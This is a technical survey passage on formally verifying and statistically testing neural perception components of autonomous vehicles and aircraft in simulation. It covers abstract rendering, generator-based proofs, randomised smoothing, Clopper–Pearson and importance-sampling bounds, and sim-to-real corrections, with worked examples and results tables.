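Girard-Satabin and colleagues wanted to write the network, the simulator and the property as one logical formula and give it to an SMT solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true. The formula describes a violation. In their toy problem, it combines four conditions:

- Every pixel of the picture is 0 or 1.
- The network's outputs follow from the pixels through the arithmetic of its layers.
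- At least one pixel in the lower half is 1, so there is an obstacle.
- The network scores "no change" higher than "change direction".

If the solver finds values that meet all four conditions, they form a picture on which the network fails. If it shows that no such values exist, the network is right on every picture with an obstacle in the lower half. There are 2⁸¹ (about 2.4 × 10²⁴) possible pictures of 9 × 9 pixels like those in the paper's illustration, too many to check one by one.

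Girard-Satabin and colleagues write in their abstract that they verified the toy network in this way, but they give no results in the experiments section and say that these will come in later versions of the paper. They describe a program, ONNX2SMT, that translates a trained network into the solvers' language. They wrote the conditions for the simulator by hand.

The toy simulator was easy to describe because it can draw any black-and-white picture. The condition that every pixel is 0 or 1 covers all of its output, so the formula doesn't need to refer to the script. But in pictures of real scenes, the pixels depend on each other. A proof that leaves out these dependencies must also cover pictures that the renderer can never draw.

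### Two pixels that move together

The smallest example has two pixels and one scene parameter. A bright marker moves from the left pixel to the right one as θ goes from 0 to 1. The right pixel has the value θ, and the left pixel has the value 1 − θ. A detector calculates

> score = left + right − 0.5

and reports the marker if the score is positive. The true score is always 0.5, so the detector is right for every θ.

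The simplest kind of proof uses interval bounds, which record only the lowest and highest value of each quantity. Each pixel lies between 0 and 1, so the lower bound on the score is 0 + 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. The proof fails because the bounds allow a picture with two dark pixels, which no θ produces.

Cutting the range of θ into k equal pieces helps. On a piece from a to a + 1/k, the right pixel is at least a and the left pixel is at least 1 − a − 1/k. The score is therefore at least

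> a + (1 − a − 1/k) − 0.5 = 0.5 − 1/k.

With two pieces, the lower limit is exactly 0, which is not quite enough. With three, it is 1/6, which completes the proof. The method needs more pieces when there are more pixels. If 50 such pairs move together and the detector subtracts 49.5 from their sum, the true score is still 0.5, but the lower limit with k pieces is 0.5 − 50/k, so the proof needs 101 pieces. If three scene parameters each needed 101 pieces, the total would be 101³, or more than a million.

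The alternative is to keep each pixel as a function of θ. Adding θ and 1 − θ gives exactly 1, so the score is 0.5 for every θ, which proves the property without splitting the parameter range.

Most steps in a renderer or a neural network are not linear, so the proof encloses each one between two straight lines. For the curve eˣ, a line through the two end points lies above the curve and a tangent lies below it. Between −1 and 0, the line through the end points and the tangent at the midpoint are at most 0.09 apart. When both lines are redrawn for the half from −0.5 to 0, they are less than 0.03 apart. Splitting a range therefore improves linear bounds too, and usually faster than it improves interval bounds. CROWN, a widely used tool for verifying neural networks, carries such lines through the network layer by layer.

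### Enclosing every image of a splat scene

*Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to a renderer that can produce realistic images. The renderer draws Gaussian splat scenes, which consist of many blurry, partly transparent blobs. Each blob has a centre, a covariance matrix that sets its size, shape and direction, an opacity o and a colour c. A program can fit the blobs to photographs of a real place, so nobody has to model the place by hand. The largest scenes had several hundred thousand blobs.

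The renderer calculates the colour of a pixel u in four steps.

1. It converts the position and covariance of every blob into the camera's coordinates.
2. It projects each blob onto the image, which gives a flat blob with centre m and covariance matrix M, and it records the blob's depth d.
3. It works out how opaque each blob is at this pixel: a = o · exp(−½ (u − m)ᵀ M⁻¹ (u − m)).
4. It sorts the blobs by depth and adds up their colours. Each blob counts with weight a, reduced by the blobs in front of it.

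Li and colleagues replace the single camera position with a range of positions and angles and carry linear bounds through all four steps. These bounds work well for moving and projecting the blobs, but poorly for inverting M and sorting the blobs.

The difficulty with the inverse is that long, thin blobs have matrices that are nearly impossible to invert. For one blob, the entries of M varied by little more than 1%, while one entry of its inverse could lie anywhere between 37.9 and 51.9. Li and colleagues avoid most of the division by using a series around a fixed reference value. For ordinary numbers, with reference r, it reads

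> 1/x = (1/r) · (1 + e + e² + e³ + …), where e = 1 − x/r,

and it converges if e is between −1 and 1. The matrix version has the same form. They calculate the first terms and add a bound on the rest. In their example, the textbook formula gave bounds with a width of 1.22, the series reduced this to 0.70, and random sampling found a width of 0.66.

Sorting breaks the link between blobs, much as interval bounds did with the two pixels. Suppose that a white blob with a = 0.8 is always one metre in front of a white blob with a = 0.5, but the depth of both is uncertain by a metre either way. The true brightness is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. If the proof bounds each depth separately, it can't tell which blob is in front, and it concludes that the brightness is between 0.6 and 1.2, although 1 is the maximum. Li and colleagues therefore replace the sorting by comparisons of pairs:

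> colour = Σᵢ aᵢ cᵢ · Πⱼ (1 − aⱼ · [dⱼ < dᵢ]),

where the bracket is 1 if blob j is in front of blob i and 0 otherwise. For a single camera position, this gives the same colour as sorting. For a range of positions, the uncertainty cancels in dⱼ − dᵢ, and the example gives exactly 0.9.

The result is an *abstract image*, which gives a lower and an upper bound for the colour of every pixel. Every image that the renderer can draw within the parameter range lies between these bounds, as do many images that it can't draw.

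*Abstract Rendering* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2025), the later conference paper by the same group, measures how tight the bounds are. The gap in the table is the average distance between a pixel's upper and lower colour bounds. It can be at most 1.73, the distance from black to white. Sampling can only underestimate the true gap, so the true value lies between the last two columns.

| Scene | Camera range | Image size | Minutes | Gap, bounds | Gap, sampling |
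|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drums | 0.1 m | 50 × 50 | 5.3 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Pine trees | 2 m | 72 × 72 | 4.1 | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| Pine trees | 10 m | 72 × 72 | 24 | 0.47 | 0.18 |
| Lego model | 5.7° of yaw | 80 × 80 | 22 | 0.51 | 0.22 |
| Garden | 0.5 m | 100 × 100 | 20 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Airport | 1.7° of roll | 160 × 160 | 30 | 0.59 | 0.22 |

Ji and colleagues report an error of up to 3% compared with sampling, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. In the airport scene, the bounds are 0.37 wider than sampling suggests, or 21% of the maximum. In every scene in the table, the bounds allow at least one pixel to have almost any colour. Several rows also depend on splitting the camera range into pieces. In the earlier paper, Li and colleagues increased the number of pieces for the 10-metre range from 100 to 200. The gap fell only from 0.47 to 0.41, and the run time rose from 48 to 82 minutes.

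The only comparable method, by Habeeb and colleagues, works on scenes built from triangles and can't handle camera rotation. Li and colleagues' method was 2 to 14 times faster in most tests, but their claim that it kept the same precision holds only for small movements. For one pine-tree view, doubling the range left the average gap at 0.05 for Habeeb's method but raised it from 0.07 to 0.24 for Li's.

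Objects in the scene can vary too. Li and colleagues also moved two trees by up to a metre and changed how red they were, with the camera fixed.

### From an abstract image to a certified network

The earlier paper ends with computing the abstract image. Ji and colleagues pass that image to CROWN, which calculates bounds on a network's score for each class. If the lower bound for "aeroplane" is above the upper bounds for all other classes, the network classifies every image in the enclosure as "aeroplane", and therefore every image that the renderer can draw from that range of camera positions.

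They tested a ResNet, an image classifier, by moving the camera in a full circle around an object at a fixed distance and height. They divided the circle into small arcs and tried to certify each one. They used splat scenes and also neural radiance fields (NeRFs), in which a network stores the colour and opacity of every point in space.

| Object | Scene type | Arcs | Correct in sampling | Proved correct | Hours |
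|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | splats | 62,832 | 96.0% | 74.5% | 19.0 |
| Car | splats | 62,832 | 96.3% | 76.7% | 14.7 |
| Truck | splats | 62,832 | 71.8% | 31.9% | 16.1 |
| Aeroplane | NeRF | 3,142 | 25.6% | 22.8% | 1.6 |
| Car | NeRF | 3,142 | 75.9% | 42.1% | 2.0 |

For the aeroplane in the splat scene, the method proved the classifier correct on 74.5% of the arcs, and sampling found a mistake on 4%. The remaining 21.5% are undecided, so the classifier may be right on all of them or wrong on some. For the truck, 40% are undecided. The figures for the aeroplane in the NeRF scene are low mostly because the classifier made mistakes on about three quarters of the arcs. The camera there looked down steeply, from 36 metres above the aeroplane at a distance of 40 metres.

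The arcs have to be very short because the verifier treats each pixel separately and may combine the left half of an image from one end of an arc with the right half of an image from the other end. With 62,832 arcs, a camera 40 metres from the aeroplane moves only about 4 millimetres along each one, and each arc takes about a second to check.

Ji and colleagues also certified a network that estimates an object's position, with an allowed error of 20%, and an object detector based on YOLO. They counted an interval as certified for the detector if every image produced a box whose confidence exceeded a threshold. As they describe it, this specification doesn't require the box to be in the right place, so it is much weaker than the recall requirement in ordinary tests. They certified 51.4% of the intervals for the aeroplane in the splat scene and 71.0% for the truck in the NeRF scene. In sampling,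 the figures were 81.5% and 100%.

### A learned generator in place of the camera

Another way to obtain a formula for g is to train a neural network to draw the images from scene parameters. Connecting this generator to the perception component gives one larger network that existing verification tools can handle. Serrano and colleagues did this for lane markings. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, extended the method to a whole run of a taxiing aircraft, using a smaller network related to TaxiNet.

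They took 10,000 images from X-Plane, reduced each to 8 × 16 grey pixels, and trained a generative adversarial network (GAN) on them. A GAN consists of a generator, which produces images, and a second network that is trained to distinguish them from the training images. The generator's inputs were the aircraft's distance from the centreline, its heading error and two random numbers, which were meant to cover everything else that changes along the runway, such as whether a dash of the centreline is in view.

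The proof then works in three steps.

1. Divide the combinations of distance and heading into small cells.
2. For each cell, calculate the range of steering angles that the controller can choose, for any values of the random numbers.
3. Work out which cells the aircraft can reach next, and repeat.

If no chain of cells leads off the runway from a starting cell, an aircraft starting there is safe. If one does, the result is inconclusive, because the bounds may include steering angles that never occur. Katz and colleagues proved that, for every image the generator can produce, the aircraft stays on the runway and reaches an area near the centre within a few seconds.

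That condition is easy to meet with a bad generator. Most verification tools accept only simple networks, so Katz and colleagues had to replace their first generator with a simpler one. One of the two simplified versions produced images with too little variety. This makes the proof easier because there are fewer images to cover, and nothing in the proof would reveal the problem. Katz and colleagues therefore calculated the distance from each training image to the most similar image the generator can produce. This measures how well the generator covers the training images, but not what those images leave out. The training images came from a single 200-metre stretch of runway. If they don't include a crossing or an afternoon shadow like those that caused TaxiNet's failures, the generator probably can't produce one.

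The random numbers also make the proof hard to interpret, because nobody can say what weather or light a given range of them represents. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) replaces them with the height of the sun, from 0° to 90°. Its generator takes this height and the state of a car approaching an obstacle in CARLA, and produces the view from the car. The generator has only 28,591 parameters and trains in about 30 seconds.

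On test images, the new generator scored 0.823 for structural similarity to the simulator's pictures, where 1 means identical, while a GAN with 3.86 million parameters scored 0.489. The new generator had an advantage because it received the true height of the sun for each picture, while the GAN's random inputs stayed at the middle of their range.

The property is that the car stops before it reaches the obstacle. Akinwande and colleagues divide distances from 0 to 60 metres and speeds from 0 to 30 metres per second into 10,000 cells. The car makes a new decision 20 times per second, so a run has up to 238 steps. Each step starts from the enclosure of the one before, and the errors multiply. If the enclosure came out just 2% too wide at every step, it would be 111 times too wide at the end. To limit this, Akinwande and colleagues combine several methods:

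- They simulate 5,000 random runs for each cell. If one ends in a collision, the cell counts as falsified.
- For the other cells, they calculate forwards which states the car can reach, and cut the cell into smaller parts if the bounds are too loose.
- If that isn't enough, they calculate backwards from the collision. They look for all states from which a collision is still possible in the remaining time, and show that the car can't be in any of them.

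They also tried calculating several steps at once, which settled only three cells.

| Generator and method | Proved safe | Falsified | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN, greyscale, earlier method | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| GAN, greyscale, Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| New generator, colour, Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

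Cai, Fan and Bak introduced the earlier method in 2025. In the colour version, nearly all of the undecided cells had not yet been analysed. Akinwande and colleagues estimate that the full calculation for these 32 × 32 pixel images would take about 3,600 GPU-hours, or 150 days on one GPU.

Almost all of the falsified cells would fail even with perfect perception, so they do not show that the perception component is bad. With the constants in the paper, full braking slows the car by 7.93 metres per second every second, so a car travelling at speed v needs at least v²/15.86 metres to stop, which is almost 57 metres at 30 metres per second. Even a car that brakes fully from the first moment hits the obstacle from about 31.5% of the starting points in the grid, and the method falsified about 35% of the cells. Compositional falsification removes such unavoidable collisions in its first step, by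 testing with perfect perception.

The proof also covers some impossible runs, because the sun can take any height at each step, whatever its height at the step before. It could be on the horizon in one image and overhead a twentieth of a second later. Cells proved safe are still safe, since the proof covers more runs than it needs to, but an impossible run could make a cell hard to prove safe, or even cause it to count as falsified.

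### Camera geometry and noisy camera positions

For simple objects, nobody needs a learned generator, because the laws of perspective already provide the formula. If a point is X metres to the side of the camera's axis and Z metres ahead, it appears

> L · X / Z

pixels from the centre of the image, where L is the focal length in pixels. With L = 1,000, a runway 45 metres wide appears 30 pixels wide from 1,500 metres away and 45 pixels wide from 1,000 metres. At every distance in between, the width is between 30 and 45 pixels, and no sampling or training is involved.

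*NNLander-VeriF* (2022) uses this kind of camera model for a network that lands an aircraft. The model links the aircraft's position to the network's input, which turns verification into a series of local robustness problems that existing tools can solve. The result assumes that the real image contains what the geometric model describes, but it doesn't depend on how well a learned generator draws runways. Katz and colleagues object that an exact geometric formula often doesn't exist for complicated real scenes. Perspective determines where the runway's edges appear in the image, but not how rain, worn paint or low sun change the pixels.

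*Randomised smoothing* needs no formula for the renderer at all. It replaces the network by a vote. For a camera position s, the tester adds random noise ε with standard deviation σ to the position, renders the scene from there, and records the network's answer. After many repetitions, the smoothed classifier returns the most common answer. If this answer has a probability of at least p, with p above one half, the smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every position within a distance

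> r = σ · z(p)

of s, where z(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. For σ = 10 centimetres and p = 0.9, z(p) is 1.28 and r is 12.8 centimetres.

The tester can only estimate p from samples, so the certificate is statistical. If all of 1,000 noisy views give the same answer, the tester can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of 2.46σ. If all of 100,000 views give the same answer, the radius grows only to 3.81σ. A larger σ also extends the radius, but it makes the noisy views differ more, so the network gives the same answer for fewer of them.

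The certificate applies only to the vote, so a car that uses the network directly isn't protected. To take the vote while driving, the car would need to know what its camera would see from many nearby positions. This helps explain why the first method of this kind, Camera-Motion Smoothing by Hu and colleagues, required a dense three-dimensional point cloud of the scene. According to Ji and colleagues, it worked only for small camera movements. A later version by Hu and colleagues divides up the camera positions and adds the noise to the image rather than to the camera position. It is more efficient but still gives conservative bounds over modest distances.

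### Which network and which renderer

A proof holds for one set of scenes, one renderer and one network. If the network is retrained, a parking lot is added to the scene or the range of camera positions is widened, the proof no longer applies and the verification has to be run again. Counterexamples found by search, however, remain useful as test cases for the new network.

In several of these studies, the researchers also changed the renderer or the network so that the proof would work. Katz and colleagues simplified their generator. Li and colleagues fitted one splat scene again with a penalty for thin blobs, because the original bounds were too loose, so the tighter bounds belong to a slightly different scene. Akinwande and colleagues replaced the perception network in the colour version of the braking test, which uses an attention mechanism, with a convolutional network that is easier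 to bound. The swap had a price in accuracy:

| Perception network | Parameters | Cells proved in 10 GPU-hours | Average distance error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 98,000 | 120 | 0.384 m |
| Attention, small | 112,000 | 55 | 0.383 m |
| Attention, original size | 1.73 million | 10 | 0.166 m |

The most accurate network was twelve times harder to prove safe than the convolutional one. An engineer who needs a proof therefore has a reason to choose the convolutional network, even though it measures distances less than half as well. It may still be the safer choice if the car stops in time with either network, but we can't tell that from the number of proved cells, which depends as much on the time limit for the proofs as on the network's behaviour.

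Rounding errors in the computation could also make a barely positive bound wrong. Akinwande and colleagues check the final signs at higher precision, but they don't claim that their bounds are safe from rounding errors inside the software library.

The number of scene parameters limits these proofs even more than the size of the network. Each proof varies at most a few quantities, such as one camera angle, or distance, speed and the height of the sun. Ji and colleagues needed 19 hours to certify one circle around the aeroplane. Certifying circles at 1,000 heights would take more than two years and still leave the heights in between unproven. By comparison, the TaxiNet tests varied six parameters, and the program behind the first error tables varied 14.

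## What sampled scenes say about the probability of failure

When a scenario has too many parameters for a proof, the tester can use simulations alone to make a weaker claim, that the system fails with probability at most p on scenes drawn from the scenario P. Because the scenes are random, the claim comes with a confidence level, such as 95%.

### Counting independent runs

Suppose that a run drawn from P fails with probability p. It passes with probability 1 − p, so n independent runs all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.1% and n = 4,000, this is only 1.8%, so a tester who has seen 4,000 passes has good reason to think that failures are rarer than one in a thousand. The bound is the value of p at which a series without failures has probability δ, where 1 − δ is the confidence:

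> (1 − p)ⁿ = δ, so p = 1 − δ^(1/n).

With 4,000 runs and 95% confidence, p is 1 − 0.05^(1/4000), or about 0.075%. For large n, the 95% bound is close to 3/n.

The 95% means that if the true failure probability is above the bound, a series without failures happens less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that this component's failure probability has a 95% chance of being below the bound, which would also depend on how good such components usually are.

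The number of scene parameters doesn't appear in the formula, so 4,000 runs give the same bound for 6 parameters as for 6,000. But showing that fewer than one run in a million fails takes 3 million runs, or almost three years at 30 seconds each. The runs must also be independent. Scenic meets this condition by drawing each scene separately, but 4,000 consecutive images from one simulated drive don't count as 4,000 tests.

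If k runs fail, the bound is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would have probability δ. Statisticians call this the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound. For 4,000 runs at 95% confidence, it gives:

| Failures | Observed rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.075% |
| 1 | 0.025% | 0.12% |
| 5 | 0.125% | 0.26% |
| 20 | 0.5% | 0.73% |

The last row roughly matches the third retrained version of TaxiNet, which left the runway in 0.5% of its runs.

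The tester must fix the number of runs in advance and report every series. Suppose a team retrains its network after each failure and starts a new series of 4,000 runs, until one series finishes without a failure. If ten successive networks each fail on 0.075% of runs, each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, and the chance that at least one passes is 40%.

### Weighting the runs that a sampler chose

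Samplers that look for failures don't draw from P, so these formulas don't apply to their runs. Suppose 10% of scenes drawn from P are near a runway crossing, but a sampler that has found failures there picks such scenes half the time. In 1,000 runs, 100 of the 500 near the crossing fail, as does 1 of the 500 elsewhere. Counting failures gives a rate of 10.1%, but weighting the two regions by their probability under P gives about 2.2%. A sampler that concentrates on a region with few failures makes the estimate too low. Halton sampling ignores the results, but its draws aren't independent, so (1 − p)ⁿ doesn't apply to it either.

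If the tester knows the density q from which the sampler drew, each failure can be given a weight:

> w(s) = P(s) / q(s), and the estimate is (1/n) · Σ w(sᵢ) over the failed runs.

Scenes near the crossing have a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and the others have a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. The estimate is (100 × 0.2 + 1 × 1.8)/1,000 = 2.18%. Sampling from P would give the same result on average, since the tenth of its scenes near the crossing fail 20% of the time and the rest fail 0.2% of the time. This method is called importance sampling.

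Determining q can be hard. A cross-entropy or bandit sampler changes q after each result, so the runs depend on each other even if the tester records every change. Scenic then discards scenes that violate a requirement, and may discard more in some places than in others. If the sampler is fixed, discarding scenes multiplies all weights by the same factor, which the tester can estimate from the share of attempts discarded under each distribution.

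Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, avoid the changing density by separating the search from the measurement. A statistical model first learns roughly where the failures are. They then draw new runs from a fixed mixture of P and a distribution h over the failure-prone region:

> q(s) = α · h(s) + (1 − α) · P(s).

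A share 1 − α of the runs still comes from P, so no weight can exceed W = 1/(1 − α), which is 1.18 for α = 0.15. Without the mixture, one failure in a region that the sampler samples a thousand times less often than P does would count as a thousand failures.

Weighted results are no longer simply 0 or 1, so the Clopper–Pearson bound doesn't apply. Dietrich and colleagues use a different one. If m is the average of the weighted results and V is their variance, then with confidence 1 − δ

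> failure probability ≤ m + √(2V · ln(2/δ) / n) + 7W · ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)).

The last term remains even if no run fails. With 4,000 runs, 95% confidence and α = 0.15, it is 0.25%, more than three times the bound from simple counting. Weighting therefore helps only if the sampler finds failures.

In a cruise-control model with a true failure rate of about 0.85%, the error of the weighted bound shrank roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of runs, and the error of simple counting shrank in proportion to 1/√n. Weighting helped only a little for a simulated drone with a true failure rate of about 1.37%. After a million runs, the bound was 1.38% with weighting and 1.43% without. Neither system had a perception component. With rendered images and 30 seconds per run, a million runs would take almost a year.

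### When real scenes follow another distribution

A failure rate under P applies to a real road or runway only if scenes there occur as often as in P. Let Q be the distribution of real scenes, and let F(s) be the probability that a run starting from s fails. If no scene is more than r times as likely under Q as under P, then

> failure rate under Q = Σ Q(s) · F(s) ≤ Σ r · P(s) · F(s) = r · (failure rate under P).

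The TaxiNet program had rain in a third of its scenes. At an airport where two thirds of scenes are rainy and nothing else differs, rainy scenes are twice as likely as in the program, so r = 2 and a bound of 0.075% becomes 0.15%. The factors multiply for independent parameters, so five parameters with r = 2 each give a total factor of 32 and raise the bound to 2.4%. These bounds are for the worst case, in which the component fails only in scenes that are more common in reality than in the program.

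If the tester knows Q, reweighting the existing runs is usually better. Reweighting reduces the effective number of runs, which *RLFTSim* (2026), a paper on traffic simulation, gives as n/κ, where κ is the sum of Q²/P over all kinds of scene. In the rain example, κ is (2/3)²/(1/3) + (1/3)²/(2/3) = 1.5, so the effective number for 4,000 runs is about 2,670.

If Q contains scenes that P excludes, no finite r exists, so there is no bound. The TaxiNet program never generated rain lighter than 25%. If drizzle makes up 5% of the scenes at a real airport, the failure rate there could be 5% even if the aircraft passes every test the program can generate.

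The bound therefore depends on where P comes from. In many of the programs described so far, P reflects the designer's choice of ranges, as in the crossing-car experiment. Other parts of P are there for convenience, such as the car models and weather types that a game happens to include.

Recorded traffic is a better basis for scene frequencies. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) calibrates each test scenario with vehicle trajectories from naturalistic driving data, and removes settings in which no car could avoid a collision. But recordings contain few examples of rare situations, so the frequencies are least certain where failures are most likely. The same paper also seeks confidence over the whole range of parameters, without relying on frequencies. It assumes that a passed test makes failure in nearby scenes less likely,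 and calculates how many tests are enough. That assumption works poorly for isolated failures, like the one Inception-v3 had among scenes it classified correctly.

### Combining tests with proofs

*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that divides a system into components and calculates a bound for the whole system from separate evidence about each. A component's *contract* consists of an assumption and a guarantee, and a run satisfies it if the guarantee holds whenever the assumption does. The evidence for a contract can be a fixed number of random simulations, with a Clopper–Pearson bound, or a proof checked by the program Lean 4. The tester can also assume a contract, for example because a manufacturer has promised it.

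If one contract holds with probability at least p₁ and another with at least p₂, the probabilities of failure add up at worst, so both hold with probability at least

> p₁ + p₂ − 1.

If the pieces of evidence are independent, their confidences multiply, so ten components at 99% confidence each have a combined confidence of only about 90%.

The main case study is an automatic emergency brake. The car must stay more than 5 metres behind the car ahead, and both travel at no more than 5.4 metres per second (about 19 kilometres per hour). The system uses the median of three distance estimates, from a radar, a laser and a camera. By assumption, the radar is accurate to 0.1 metres if the car ahead is at least 1.8 metres wide, and the laser is equally accurate without rain or snow. If both conditions hold, two of the three estimates are within 0.1 metres of the truth, so the median is too, however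 wrong the camera is. Both conditions hold in about 35% of the scenes under P. The tool counts these as passed without simulating them, so it can run all its simulations on the other 65%.

Vin and colleagues also proved that the controller brakes fully when the measured distance is too short. They assumed that full braking slows the car as expected with a probability of at least 99%. After eight hours of simulation, the results were:

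| | Perception tested on all scenes | With the sensor guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes counted | 3,594 | 5,519 |
| Scenes simulated | 3,594 | 3,643 |
| Failures | 220 | 197 |
| Perception accurate, at least | 92.55% | 95.59% |
| Car keeps its distance, at least | 91.55% | 94.59% |

The last row follows from the one above it, since 0.9255 + 0.99 − 1 = 0.9155. Its confidence is 99.9% × 99.9%, or 99.8%.

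However, the two columns are inconsistent. In the second series, 5.4% of the simulated scenes failed. If scenes covered by the sensor guarantees never fail, the rate over all scenes should be about 3.6%. The first series should then have had roughly 128 failures, but it had 220. Chance can't explain such a large difference. Either the simulated sensors sometimes violated their guarantees or the two series differed in some other way. If the sensors violated them, the 95.59% figure is wrong, because the first series alone shows with 99.9% confidence that perception was accurate in at most about 95% of scenes.

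The second case study is a drone that flies along a wall in the simulator AirSim. No run failed. With simulation alone, 1,752 passes gave a lower bound of 99.61% on the probability of passing, at 99.9% confidence (0.001^(1/1752)). The tool then used the assumed accuracy of the sensors to count 1,980 scenes as passed without simulating them. Together with 1,738 simulated passes, these raised the bound to 99.81%. Claude Code, an AI programming tool, wrote the drone proofs in a few minutes, whereas the researchers took a long time to write the braking proofs by hand. Lean checks each proof, so it would have rejected a wrong one.

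Neither case study ran a neural network on images. The sensors, including the camera, take the true distance or position from the simulator and add errors to it. Vin and colleagues state that the guarantees hold only for the simulated system. The guarantees also depend on P, so the laser guarantee would cover fewer scenes in a rainier place.

### Checking an old model against new data

ScenicProver leaves open whether a bound still applies after conditions change. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* proposes a three-step method for measuring this.

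1. Divide the system's possible states into tiles and record how far the perception component's estimates are off in each. If 20 of 200 estimates in a tile have a certain error, the true frequency is probably between 6% and 15%. The model keeps all of these intervals, and with confidence 1 − α they contain the true frequencies.
2. Give the model to a model checker, a program that calculates the lowest probability of safe behaviour for any frequencies within the intervals. Call the result 1 − β.
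3. Collect data in the new environment. For each tile, calculate how likely it is, given the new data, that the new frequencies lie within the old intervals. The median over all tiles is the conformance score 1 − γ.

If the score is high, the old guarantee probably still applies. A standard hypothesis test would only show whether the two environments differ detectably, and with enough data they almost certainly will.

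The researchers tried this on a simulated agent that moves towards a target whose position it can only estimate, then shifted the estimates in one direction. Four new data sets from the original environment scored between 0.65 and 0.78, and ten with shifts of 2.45 units or more all scored 0. But in those ten, the agent's success rate had fallen from 100% to between 50.5% and 2.5%, so counting successes would have revealed the problem too. The researchers left smaller shifts out of the table because they couldn't classify them conclusively, but a tester would need the score most in these cases.

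The median is also weaker than the guarantee requires. Almost half of the tiles could have a score of 0 without changing it. The researchers chose it because the lowest score often came from a tile with hardly any data. Even the lowest score would be too optimistic, since the guarantee requires all the intervals to hold at once. If each of the agent's 576 tiles had a score of 0.99, the chance that all the intervals hold would be about 0.3%.

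The second experiment did use images, from which a network estimated the position of a small car that has to build up speed in a valley to get over a hill. The method guaranteed a 99.91% chance of reaching the top, but the paper reports this guarantee for only two starting points, both near the top, with the car at or close to full speed. The researchers name the size of the model as the main limitation.

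### Many simulated runs and a few real ones

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) points out that repeating simulations reduces sampling error but not the errors in the simulator. Several groups therefore add a small number of real tests. Most of this work concerns robot arms, where a real test takes a few minutes and a failure does little harm.

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, recreate each real test in the simulator, which gives pairs of results, and run many more simulations without a real counterpart. The estimate is

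> average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score) over the pairs.

If the robot succeeds in 80% of all simulations, but in the paired tests it succeeds in 82% of the simulated runs and 70% of the real ones, the estimated real success rate is 80% minus the 12-point gap, or 68%. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses the same kind of estimate and recreates the real scene with Gaussian splats.

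The correction makes the estimate right on average even if the simulator is bad, but a bad simulator doesn't make it more precise. There is a gain only if the differences within the pairs vary less than the real scores do. If simulated and real scores vary equally, their correlation must be above 0.5. Badithela and colleagues used 60 pairs in each experiment:

| Robot policy | Correlation | Real tests saved |
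|---|---|---|
| Trained on one object | 0.72 | over 25% |
| Trained on seven objects | 0.59 | over 20% |
| The same, easier starting positions | −0.05 | none |

The pairs limit how much adding simulations can help. In a check with up to 50,000 simulations, the best method had reached that limit by 5,000.

The guarantee assumes that all test conditions are independent draws from the real distribution, and that the tester randomly picks which ones to test physically. The experiments only approximate these assumptions, because the real tests used about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, while the additional simulations used objects from a public collection.

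For rare failures, pairs help much less. A system can fail in reality either where the simulation also fails or where it passes, so

> real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + share of runs that fail only in reality.

Suppose that in 60 pairs of simulated and real runs, no run fails only in reality. The formula for runs without failure then gives an upper bound of 4.9%, at 95% confidence, on the share of runs that fail only in reality. Lowering this bound to 0.075% takes 4,000 real runs with no such failure, as many as without a simulator. Simulation can therefore reduce the number of real runs needed to measure an average success rate, but this argument doesn't reduce the number needed to show that failures are very rare.

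A simulator can also guide the choice of real tests. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) combines many runs of a substitute that is easier to run with a few runs of the target system to predict where the target will fail. This helps find failures, but the tests are no longer chosen at random, so their failure rate needs the same weighting as an adaptive sampler's.

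*Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (Chen and Weng, 2026) uses simulators in a way that can't invalidate the guarantee. Each candidate value of the real failure rate is assigned an imaginary gambler, who starts with 1 euro and bets on each real run at odds that would be fair if that candidate were correct. If the candidate is correct, its gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 euros, so the tester can rule out any candidate whose gambler gets there.

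For a candidate rate of 5%, a gambler who starts with 1 euro and stakes everything on "pass" multiplies the money by 1/0.95 with each success and reaches 20 euros after 59 passes, the same number that the formula for runs without failure requires. A single failure would leave this gambler with nothing, so smaller stakes are better when some failures are likely, and the simulators' results help the gambler choose them. A bad simulator leads to bad bets and a wider range of remaining candidates, but the odds stay fair, so the 5% limit on the error probability still holds. The tester may also stop at any time, unlike with a Clopper–Pearson bound.

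So far, Chen and Weng have given only synthetic examples. Their proof assumes that the real runs are independent and come from one fixed distribution. If the tester does all the real runs on a few sunny days, the bound is valid for sunny days, but Q may be quite different for the rest of the year.

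## Whether failures found in simulation recur in the real world

To find out how many runs fail only in reality, someone has to produce the same scene twice, once in the simulator and once in front of real sensors, and compare the results. There are four possible outcomes:

| | Fails in reality | Passes in reality |
|---|---|---|
| Fails in simulation | a (the failure recurs) | b (false alarm) |
| Passes in simulation | c (missed failure) | d (both pass) |

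Let *a* be the number of scenes where the component fails both in simulation and in the real world, *b* the number where it fails only in simulation, and *c* the number where it fails only in the real world. Then *a*/(*a* + *b*) is the share of simulated failures that recur, and *c*/(*a* + *c*) is the share of real failures that the simulator misses.

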